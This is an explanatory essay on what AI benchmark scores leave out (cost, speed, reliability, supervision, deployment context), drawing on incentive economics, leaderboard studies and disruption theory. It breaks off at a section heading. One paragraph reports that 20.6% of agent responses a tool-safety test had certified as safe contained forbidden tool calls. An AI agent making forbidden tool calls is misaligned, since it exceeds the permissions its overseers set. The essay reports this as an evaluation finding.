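# What AI evaluations miss when one benchmark dominates: cost, speed, reliability, autonomy and deployment context

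## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use it to compare AI systems, most often by the percentage of tasks each one solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and leaderboards rank systems by them. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST expects such results to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy and how to use them. The percentage of tasks solved does not measure what the system cost to run, how long it took, whether it would succeed again on a second attempt, how much human help it needed, or whether the result would hold outside the test.

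Benchmarks are older than today's AI, and early ones mostly measured hardware speed. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of metric the most crucial part of benchmarking because it determines what the benchmark is for. The TOP500 list, for example, ranks supercomputers by their performance on a program that solves systems of linear equations. In the mid-2000s, when power consumption had become a worry, a working group combined that ranking with power-draw figures to produce a second list, the Green500, on which a machine can rank differently.

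### The parts of an AI test

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers charge by the token. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices ranging from $0.10 per million input tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, a job that reads 300,000 tokens costs $0.03 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $4.50 with Claude Opus 4.1, excluding the charge for output.

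A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the field has no widely accepted definition of an agent, and describes being an agent as a matter of degree that depends on properties such as autonomy and goal-directed behaviour.

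The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a model into an agent. The harness is the software that runs the tests and records the results, but usage varies between papers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", while *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, ⟨model, harness⟩, in which "harness" means the scaffold.

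A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. If the task is to book a flight, the agent searches, fills in forms and finally writes that it has booked the seat. As Anthropic explains, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a careful harness checks there instead of relying on the agent's statement. The harness marks the rollout as a pass or a failure, repeats this for every task, and counts the passes. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks run and reported together. For example, Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in 21,730 rollouts, which cost about $40,000.

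Most benchmarks are capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do. Safety evaluations measure whether a system could or would cause harm, which takes several kinds of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists some of them separately from capability evaluations. Safeguard testing attacks a system's protections to find gaps. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Uplift studies measure whether a model makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search. The categories overlap, because evaluators run some capability tests for safety reasons, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

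Leaderboard and safety evaluators can use the same rollout, but they read different parts of it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) observes that a leaderboard may need only the final answer and the correct answer. A safety evaluator needs the tool calls and the refusals. When Masters and colleagues re-examined the published records of GAP, a tool-safety test, they found that 20.6% of the agent responses GAP had certified as safe contained forbidden tool calls.

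### One value out of a longer list

An agent's performance has at least six parts: success rate, cost, time, run-to-run variation, supervision and conditions of use. The headline score is only the success rate. For example, a hypothetical customer-support agent might solve 80% of the tickets in a test, at $4 and nine minutes a ticket. It might solve some tickets every time and others only occasionally, and it might need a person to approve each refund. All of this might hold only for tickets in English, with access to the shop's order database.

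Cost and time can vary widely even when the model stays the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a case in which one model built a computer game twice from the same prompt. Working as a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller scaffold with several cooperating agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. Only the second attempt would pass a pass-or-fail benchmark, but whether a working game was worth the extra $191 and 5 hours 40 minutes depends on the user.

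A primary benchmark is the test whose score decides how people rank and discuss systems. A secondary dimension is a property that matters to users or to risk but is not part of the primary score. "Secondary" refers to a property's place in the ranking, not its importance. For a hospital, the rate of dangerous errors may matter more than any other property. Von Laszewski and colleagues use the words differently. They count running time, accuracy and efficiency as primary metrics, and robustness or ease of use as secondary qualities, regardless of which one a leaderboard sorts by. A property can also stop being secondary, as power draw did in supercomputing when the Green500 ranked machines by it.

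*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that results usually circulate as only a model, a benchmark and a score. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The figure is GPT-5's accuracy on an advanced-mathematics portion of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family, as published by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, the paper found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template. Published results also seldom include cost, which is unsurprising when even basic settings are missing.

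### Three ways a dimension goes missing

To compare systems fairly, evaluators often give them all the same tools, prompts and limits. If every coding agent in a test gets the same file editor, the scores cannot show how much a better editor would have helped any of them. Evaluators accept this limitation deliberately, and often with good reason. The International Network advises always scoring every model the same way, but says that whether to use identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives little idea of what that model could do.

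A protocol that allows only one scaffold can produce a valid score while hiding how much the scaffold affects it, and that effect can be large. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark, Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the difference is between one solved task and six, and they caution that the comparison did not equalise the computing power each scaffold used. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a scaffold built for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one.

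Averaging results into one score discards information the harness recorded about which tasks an agent fails and how often. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both pass 40 of their 50 runs, for a score of 80%. One fails the same two tasks every time and always passes the other eight. The other fails each task exactly once. A user can avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but can't predict which task the second will fail next. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, makes this point from tests of 14 models with five runs per task. It adds that an average also treats all failures as equal. A badly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one failure.

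Evaluations usually record whether an agent completed a task, but not how much money or time it used. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents differ widely in cost but that evaluations rarely report it. Failed runs often go unreported too. Masters and colleagues audited 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed, broken or skipped rollouts next to the headline score. Leaving these runs out can change the score itself. If an agent crashes on 10 of 100 tasks and solves 72 of the remaining 90, it scores 72% when the crashes count as failures and 80% when the harness drops them. Most of this missing information is not hard to collect. Anthropic notes that once a team has an automated test running, it can track waiting time, token use, cost per task and error rates on the same tasks without extra effort.

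How to recover the missing information depends on why it is missing. If the protocol was fixed, evaluators have to run new tests under other conditions. Results hidden by an average can be recovered from the old records, provided the evaluator kept them. When nobody recorded the dimension, the only complete remedy is to run everything again. That is expensive, and it may no longer reproduce the same system because developers keep changing their models and tools. Masters and colleagues go further and treat unpreserved rollouts as lost.

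### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose now that an evaluator has recorded a second dimension, the average cost of an attempt. Three invented agents come out as follows.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $4 |
| B | 70% | $1 |
| C | 65% | $2 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it solves more tasks and costs less. B is the better purchase no matter how much a buyer values a solved task, so the buyer can rule out C. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, which in this table consists of A and B.

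The choice between A and B depends on how much a solved task is worth to the user and how much damage a failure does. A solves ten more tasks in every hundred and costs $3 more per attempt. If a solved task is worth *v* dollars and a failure costs nothing beyond the fee, A is worth 0.8*v* − 4 per attempt and B is worth 0.7*v* − 1. A is the better choice when 0.1*v* is more than 3, that is, when a solved task is worth more than $30. If each failure also does *h* dollars of damage, the condition becomes *v* + *h* > 30, so costly failures favour A. Further testing on the same tasks won't reveal *v* or *h*, because neither is a property of the agents.

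Real systems show the same pattern. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Neither model is better on both accuracy and cost, so the researchers' leaderboard shows the frontier of the two and users can choose the tradeoff they prefer.

Comparing systems by dominance has a weakness that is an argument for keeping one primary measure. The result depends on which dimensions are in the table. If C finishes in one minute and B takes ten, B no longer dominates C, and C is back on the frontier. With run-to-run variation, supervision and a few conditions of use added, almost every system is best at something. The table is then complete, but it gives little help in choosing between systems. A single score at least produces a ranking. NIST's notice acknowledges that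 automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

Leaving these dimensions out can lead to a wrong decision or be harmless, as the two invented agents show. A buyer who sees only the success rates will choose A. If a solved task is worth $100 to that buyer, A yields $76 per attempt after costs and B yields $69, so A is still the right choice. If a solved task is worth $10, A yields $4 and B yields $6. The buyer then earns $2 less per attempt than with B, or $200,000 less over 100,000 attempts, even though the success rates were accurate.

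## Why one dominant score pushes other dimensions out of view

Rankings affect which systems people buy, fund and write about, so developers have a reason to climb them. When a ranking counts only the success rate, developers may work on raising it even where their users would prefer a lower price. That leaves less engineering time for making the system cheaper or more reliable.

### Effort follows the reward

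Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before AI leaderboards existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought bonuses would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. The standard model gave the worker a single task, so a bonus could only change how hard the worker tried. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes several tasks, so a bonus also changes how the worker divides time among them.

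In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can measure only some of them. It pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. In one version, each additional hour of work is harder on the worker than the last, whichever task it goes to. If the bonus covers one task and nothing rewards the others, the worker puts all the extra effort into that task.

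Suppose a developer can divide ten units of engineering effort between *m*, which raises the measured success rate, and *u*, which reduces unmeasured run-to-run variation. Users value the result at √(*m*·*u*), so improving either quality is worth more to them when the other is high.

| Effort on *m* | Effort on *u* | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A developer whose reward depends only on the score chooses the top row. Users would be best off with the bottom row, which would come last in a ranking by success rate. The value falls to exactly zero because of the formula, but a capable but erratic agent is usually worth something in practice. How much users lose depends on how much they need both qualities at once. If they valued the sum *m* + *u* instead, every split would be worth 10, and they would lose nothing when the developer chased the score.

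In the severe case, a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their model is then a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would pull all of the contractor's attention towards speed. The fixed fee works only because the model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the customer asks. More generally, rewarding one activity becomes less worthwhile as the activities that compete with it for time become harder to measure. The usual response to a missing dimension is to try to measure it, but this result suggests that another option is to attach less reward to the score.

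The distortion shrinks when the two kinds of effort help each other. For the teacher, if the exam measures basic skills without error and nobody can measure higher-order thinking, the best bonus for basic skills is B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more of each kind of teaching. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly further teaching of higher-order thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. When the two compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller than B₁, possibly below zero. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁. In both cases, the best bonus moves towards zero if the exam is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

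A spillover has a similar effect in the ten-unit example. Suppose every unit of *m* also adds half a unit of steadiness. Putting all ten units into *m* then gives users √(10 × 5), or about 7.1, and no other split does better. If the spillover is only a quarter of a unit, putting everything into *m* gives 5.0, while the best split gives about 5.8. For AI agents, work that raises the success rate could improve other dimensions or worsen them. Teaching an agent to stop repeating failed steps may raise its success rate and lower its cost, whereas letting it make many more attempts may raise both its success rate and its cost.

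The model applies to AI only by analogy. Developers have no contract with a leaderboard, and they also earn money from customers who notice cost and speed. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from ordinary firms. In the electronics industry, for example, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This supports the reasoning about measurement and incentives, but it doesn't show how much AI developers neglect what a benchmark leaves out.

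The model also differs from AI evaluation in that nobody can measure its neglected tasks, while a harness can easily record cost and waiting time. In the model, an employer who can measure a task exactly can get as much of it as they want by paying for it. So if developers neglect cost, rewarding low cost in the ranking should largely correct that. Neglect is harder to correct for properties such as how much supervision an agent needs in a real office, which even a careful evaluator can measure only roughly.

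### A leaderboard's order and a user's order

Even if developers never changed their behaviour, a ranking by accuracy would still mislead many of the people who consult it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) made this argument about leaderboards for language software in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They compared two utility functions, which describe how much benefit a person gets from a product. One reproduces a leaderboard's order, and the other represents practitioners, the people who put the models to use. Both functions rise with accuracy, but only the practitioners' function also rises when a model becomes smaller or faster or uses less power.

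A model can therefore top a leaderboard and be useless to someone who can't run it. Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It had the best results on several tasks, but outside researchers couldn't fully reproduce it because of its size, and OpenAI restricted access to it.

Rank also doesn't reflect improvements that fail to move a model past another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple word-sequence model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. A lightweight model that scored 85% would suit many users, but it would not take first place, so developers who want to top the table have no reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky saw this pattern on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, where most entries were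 large models with scores above 85%. The leaderboard displayed model size but didn't use it in the ranking, so displaying it gave developers little extra reason to build smaller models.

Practitioners also disagree about which dimensions matter most. Programmers of multiplayer games care a great deal about latency, while researchers may care more about accuracy, since a reviewer might reject a paper whose model doesn't beat the best published result. If efficiency were added to the ranking, someone would still have to choose whose weights to use, and no single order could satisfy everyone.

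Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that developers built cheaper models even when rankings didn't reward them for it. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's measured language understanding. Another model, ELECTRA, did about as well as BERT-based models on a leading benchmark and could train up to several hundred times faster. Because lower costs were already enough of a reward for this work, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim only that there would be more of it if rankings rewarded it too. Their opinion paper doesn't estimate how much more. The SNLI pattern is also weak evidence, because large models were more accurate and people tend to submit their most accurate model.

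### More benchmarks, few new dimensions

Publishing more scores doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for example, included results on nineteen benchmarks. If the same models do well on every benchmark in such a table, each result adds little information to the others. And a table that reports only success rates gives readers no information about cost, however many benchmarks it includes.

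Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, proposed a way to measure how much of this breadth is real. They start with a grid that has a row for each task and a column for each model, with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. They subtract each task's average pass rate, so that what remains is how models differ and not how hard the tasks are. They then break the remaining variation into uncorrelated components, each with a share λ of the total. The effective dimensionality is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

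ED = 1 / Σλᵢ²

If a single component accounts for all the variation, ED is 1, and all the tasks separate the models in the same way. If four components account for 25% each, ED is 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4.

Sha and Zhao measured the ED of 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories but an ED of only 1.5, because one component holds 81% of the variation. Three categories are simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and models that do well on one of them tend to do well on the others. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, combined six benchmarks and had an ED of 1.7 across 4,576 models. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

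The number of categories can also understate a benchmark's breadth. BigCodeBench has one self-assigned label, practical coding, but an ED of 29. Sha and Zhao present ED as an upper bound and a quick check for redundancy, not as a count of skills, and their own tests supported far fewer than 29 components. Only about eight stood out when they compared the results with randomly shuffled ones. When they split the models into random halves, only one component reappeared clearly and a second one marginally.

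ED also depends on which models are in the grid. With 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's ED drops from 29 to 7. Two tasks can also test different skills that today's models happen to acquire together, and that redundancy might disappear with the next generation. The paper is a preprint, and several entries in its reference list have placeholder identifiers. It also gives the largest component of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as 34.4% of the variation in one place and 50.5% in another, and only 34.4% is compatible with the reported ED of 7.9. The comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than any single value, since their order stayed the same when the researchers cut six of the grids to the same size.

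*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. Epoch AI looked for components in the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks into one number. The largest component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark shown counted positively towards it. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's GPT-5 at the other, which explains the title. Many models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar results, which may make the common pattern look stronger than it is.

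Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not produce exceptional performance in mathematics.

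In the deep case, work on the measured score also improves abilities that nobody tests, as in the ten-unit example. In the contingent case, developers improve whatever has a benchmark, and abilities without one get no such push. Correlations alone can't show which case holds, because a strong common factor is compatible with many separate abilities. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, an analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities and not simply how many abilities there are.

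### How often evaluations leave the other dimensions out

In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) screened 138 academic and industry papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that proposed or applied ways to evaluate agents. They recorded whether each paper had at least one measure in each of four categories. Of the 84 papers, 83% had technical measures, 53% had safety measures, 30% had economic measures, and 30% had human-centred measures, such as trust, ease of use or fit with a team's work. Only 15% had both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time.

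These figures show a gap between technical and human-centred evaluation, but they don't show how often papers omit cost or speed. The review counts latency and token use as technical measures, so the 83% includes papers that report both as well as papers that report only accuracy. The breakdown by publication type is also inconsistent with that total. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but the overall share can't be lower than both. They may have used different denominators, since one of their charts covers all 138 papers, but until this is resolved, the totals are safer to use than the comparison between academic and industry papers.

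In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) drew on public administration research to list what a government office would need from a benchmark before it put an agent to work. The tasks should be meaningful, realistic, drawn from public-sector work and linked into a process. The benchmark should also report cost and whether the agent treats different groups of people fairly.

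The researchers searched for papers on agent benchmarks, found about 1,300, and had a language model label each one against these requirements. To check the labels, they read 54 of the papers themselves, with two people assigned to each. They found that 20.7% of papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, one paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither. No benchmark met all the requirements.

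The labels are more reliable for some requirements than for others. On a scale where zero is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the model and the human readers agreed at 100% on cost, 78.5% on fairness and only 29.2% on whether a benchmark followed a process. The model judged the process requirement met much more often than the humans did, so it is less likely to have missed a complete benchmark there. It judged public-sector relevance met less often, so it could have missed one on that requirement. The finding that no benchmark was complete rests mostly on cost and fairness, since those two alone rule out every paper but one. The perfect agreement on cost is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because fewer than one in ten of the hand-checked papers reported cost.

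Rystrøm and colleagues also considered checking for robustness, but left it out because papers defined it too differently. This suggests a reason for neglect that has little to do with rankings. A property with no agreed definition is hard to report, and studies with human users take time and money. In the review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, 72% of technical measures referred to a formal benchmark, while 18% of human-centred measures used a validated instrument. Both reviews show that the gap is common, but neither compares fields with a dominant score to fields without one, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from incentives and how much from convenience.

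### The case for one primary measure

A single scale makes it possible to track progress across models released years apart. A benchmark stops separating models once the best of them solve nearly everything, so an old model and a current one may have no informative test in common, and a table of separate benchmark scores would have too many gaps to compare them. Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one index. It works out their relative difficulty from models that took more than one, and gives a higher index value to models that do well on the harder ones.

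This defence is convincing for tracking capability, but it supports summarising many tests rather than letting one dominate. It also doesn't apply to usefulness. If a developer halves a model's price and leaves its scores unchanged, the index stays the same, though the price cut would matter more to many buyers than a higher score.

A combined score is also more reliable for ranking a large group of models than for identifying the best one. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 97% of pairs of models kept the same order and nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth. When they drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of them. With weights close to equal, it still changed in 12%. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

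Another argument for a single measure is that it helps predict results on other benchmarks. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. Someone who knows how a model ranks in one area can therefore make a decent guess about another without paying for a second evaluation. With a common scale, Epoch AI can also estimate a model's score on each benchmark from its index value.

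One score can be a less reliable guide to the others when buyers are choosing among recent models that are close to one another, as they usually are. Epoch AI warns that its correlations rest on few models and that a wide range of release dates pushes them up, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. In the Open LLM Leaderboard data, ED was about 1.4 among moderately strong models but 2.5 among the strongest. Scores in mathematics and in a test of multi-step reasoning had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a set of 188 mostly well-known models. All of these correlations are between success rates, so they provide no basis for guessing what a system costs or how often it needs help.

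The argument that a single score keeps researchers honest is harder to answer. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for students of computing and electrical engineering, describes a common failure in which researchers report many metrics and then emphasise whichever looks best. If a new system is no better than the old one and a researcher compares them on ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance would be lower if the metrics were related, but researchers would still be tempted to emphasise the best result. Developers who can choose among cost, speed, reliability and accuracy can nearly always find a measure that favours their system.

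Krishnamachari makes a strong case for choosing one primary metric before the experiment and keeping to it, but also recommends choosing a small set of secondary metrics, including cost or overhead, and reporting them whether or not they look good. By that guidance, a method that gains 3% on the primary metric but multiplies overhead by ten is not a clear winner. A leaderboard operator can prevent selective reporting by fixing the list of required figures in advance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend much the same thing, since developers have little incentive to volunteer unflattering numbers. How to weigh those figures against each other is a separate design problem.

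Fixing the metric in advance keeps a single comparison honest, but over many rounds of competition it also strengthens the incentive that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because every developer knows where to direct effort. Whether that does harm depends on where the systems start. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves call the leaderboard approach remarkably successful at producing more accurate models, and when models fail at most tasks, accuracy may be exactly what users lack. Suppose a system has 9 units of *u* but only 1 of *m*, and the developer can add ten more units. The best plan puts nine into *m* and one into *u*, for a user value of 10. Putting all ten into *m* gives 9.95, so users lose almost nothing when the developer chases the score. If the system starts with 10 of each, putting the next ten units entirely into *m* gives 14.1, while an even split gives 15.

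## How competition brings neglected dimensions forward

Customers can correct some of the neglect that a ranking causes, because they pay for the whole product, not only its score. Once several products do well enough on the leading measure, customers may start choosing by price, speed or convenience, which gives suppliers a reason to improve those. Clayton Christensen described this process in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), drawing heavily on the history of computer disk drives.

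### Disk drives and performance oversupply

Buyers used to judge disk drives mainly by capacity. Christensen compared the capacity of new drives with the disk capacity of the typical computer of each kind, which he took as a measure of need. From the mid-1970s, the disk capacity of the typical mainframe, a large business computer, grew about 15% a year, while the capacity of the 14-inch drives built for mainframes grew about 22% a year. At those rates, if drives exactly met the need at the start, new ones would exceed it by about 80% ten years later. Christensen called this performance oversupply, which means that a product offers more on the leading measure than most buyers can use.

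Meanwhile, new firms were selling smaller drives that were worse by that measure. Christensen compared two typical drives from 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per MB | $50 | $200 |
| Weight | 21 lb | 6 lb |

Minicomputers were mid-sized machines that used 8-inch drives, and their makers had little reason to want the smaller 5.25-inch drive. Makers of the new desktop computers wanted it because they needed a small, light drive with a low total price and could manage with 10 MB. Their orders paid for further development, and the capacity of small drives grew faster than the needs of minicomputer buyers. Eventually the small drive held enough for a minicomputer too, so the larger drive's extra capacity was worth little and buyers could choose by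 size and price. The 3.5-inch drive later followed a similar path from portable computers to desktops.

Established firms often had working prototypes of the smaller drives. But their best customers were asking for more capacity, so the firms spent their development money on that, much as a developer that follows a leaderboard focuses on the success rate.

Christensen also adopted a consultancy's account in which buyers typically choose by functionality until several products have enough of it, then by reliability, then by convenience and finally by price. Because price comes last, buyers who stop choosing by the leading measure won't necessarily pick the cheapest product. A company choosing among AI models that are all capable enough might pay more for the one that fails less often.

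Christensen later distinguished two ways a rival can start. In low-end disruption, it sells a good-enough product to the least demanding customers of an existing market. In new-market disruption, it sells to customers who weren't buying before, as manufacturers of 5.25-inch drives did with desktop computer makers.

### Diminishing returns to a higher score

Christensen concentrated on why established firms respond too late, while Ron Adner's *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002) explains why buyers accept a product that is worse on the leading measure. In his model, each buyer has a functional threshold, a minimum performance below which they won't take a product at any price. Above it, they value every improvement, but less than the one before. As products improve, buyers become less willing to pay for further improvement and more responsive to price. A cheaper product that meets the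 threshold can therefore win while it is still behind on performance.

Whether it wins also depends on how far different groups of buyers value the same things. If desktop and minicomputer makers had wanted entirely different qualities in a drive, each technology would have stayed in its own market. If each group had valued the other technology's strengths equally, the two would have competed for both markets. In Adner's model, disruption occurs when the overlap in preferences is lopsided, so one technology comes to appeal to the other's customers but not the reverse.

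When higher scores bring diminishing returns, the top-ranked AI model can be the worse purchase. Suppose a buyer gains $1 for every point a model scores up to 60, the level that meets the buyer's needs, and $0.02 for every point beyond. One model scores 70 and costs $3, and another scores 60 and costs $0.30. After subtracting the price, the first is worth 60 + (10 × 0.02) − 3 = $57.20 to the buyer, and the second is worth 60 − 0.30 = $59.70, which is $2.50 more.

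If the buyer's needs extend to 65 points, the order reverses. The first model is worth 65 + (5 × 0.02) − 3 = $62.10, while the second is still worth $59.70. The two are worth the same when needs stop at about 62.6 points, so a small error in estimating how much capability a buyer can use can lead to recommending the wrong model.

Now suppose both models improve by ten points and their prices stay the same. The buyer who needs 65 points gets $62.30 from the more expensive model and $64.80 from the cheaper one, and switches to the cheaper one. But if the buyer's need also rises to 75 points, the buyer gets $72.10 from the more expensive model and $69.70 from the cheaper one, and stays with the more expensive one. Better products cause oversupply only if they improve faster than needs grow, and needs may grow because better models lead people to attempt harder work.

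The same arithmetic applies to speed or any other neglected dimension. A ten-point lead is worth $0.20 when both models exceed the buyer's needs, so an equally priced rival can overcome it by being slightly faster. When both models fall short, the lead is worth $10, and the rival's extra speed would have to be worth more than that to the buyer.

A company with the leading model can also respond. In the example where needs stop at 60, it could keep the buyer by charging less than $0.50, but it would then give up more than $2.50 on each sale to customers who would have paid $3. It can avoid that loss by selling a separate, cheaper version. In *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, Adner and Zemsky (2005) found that the threat of disruption depends on whether firms can charge different buyers different prices, as well as on how fast each technology advances, how many firms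 use it and how large the groups of buyers are. Competition can therefore produce cheaper or faster products without displacing the established firms.

### Critics of the theory

The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The Disruption Machine*, a 2014 *New Yorker* essay, that Christensen had relied on selected cases and that some of the supposed victims of disruption had done well. The disk-drive maker Seagate and the steelmaker U.S. Steel, for example, were still among the leaders of their industries. Christensen replied in a magazine interview that he had already dealt with her points in later books.

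King and Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked experts on each industry whether the established firms had been improving their products, whether the improvements had gone beyond what customers needed, whether the firms could have responded to the new rival, and whether they suffered because they didn't. Only seven of the 77 cases had all four of these elements of the theory.

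Later that year, Christensen and two co-authors restated the theory more narrowly in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* and complained that people applied the term to almost any successful newcomer. Their response addresses criticism of loose uses of the word, but it is weaker against King and Baatartogtokh, whose cases came from Christensen himself.

A better defence is that the four elements can be judged separately. Seagate's survival is evidence against the claim that established firms fail, but buyers might still have begun choosing drives by size rather than capacity. A study summarised by Foresight for Development found many aspects of the theory exaggerated, and it distinguishes three kinds of disruption, any of which can happen without the others. Technology disruption occurs when a new technology overtakes the dominant one on the primary measure. Firm disruption occurs when a company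 using the new technology overtakes the largest company using the old one. Demand disruption occurs when products based on the new technology take the larger share of the market.

Only the claim about buyers' needs has to be true to explain how cost or speed becomes important in AI. That claim is also uncertain, because the experts King and Baatartogtokh consulted often found no sign that products had exceeded what customers needed. Oversupply should therefore be tested in each market rather than assumed.

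### Supercomputers and electricity

Supercomputing shows that a neglected dimension, in this case energy efficiency, can also become important while buyers still want much more of the leading one, speed. On the first Green500 list, in November 2007, the most efficient machine performed about 0.36 billion calculations per second per watt. In June 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier led the TOP500 speed ranking with about 1.1 quintillion calculations per second and came second on the Green500, with about 52 billion per watt. It drew roughly 21 megawatts. At the best efficiency of 2007, it would have needed about 3,100 megawatts, as much as several large power stations produce.

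The speed of the fastest machine rose about 2,300-fold between those two lists, so the laboratories that buy supercomputers clearly still wanted more speed in 2007. Electricity mattered because it limited how much faster the machines could become. The Green500 made efficiency visible, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement, since chip makers also needed efficient designs for phones and ordinary data centres.

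Cost could become important in AI in the same way. An agent that works for hours uses many more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, so a developer that wants agents to attempt longer tasks has to make each step cheaper. Falling AI costs are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that buyers have all the capability they can use.

### Cheap open models with a minority of use

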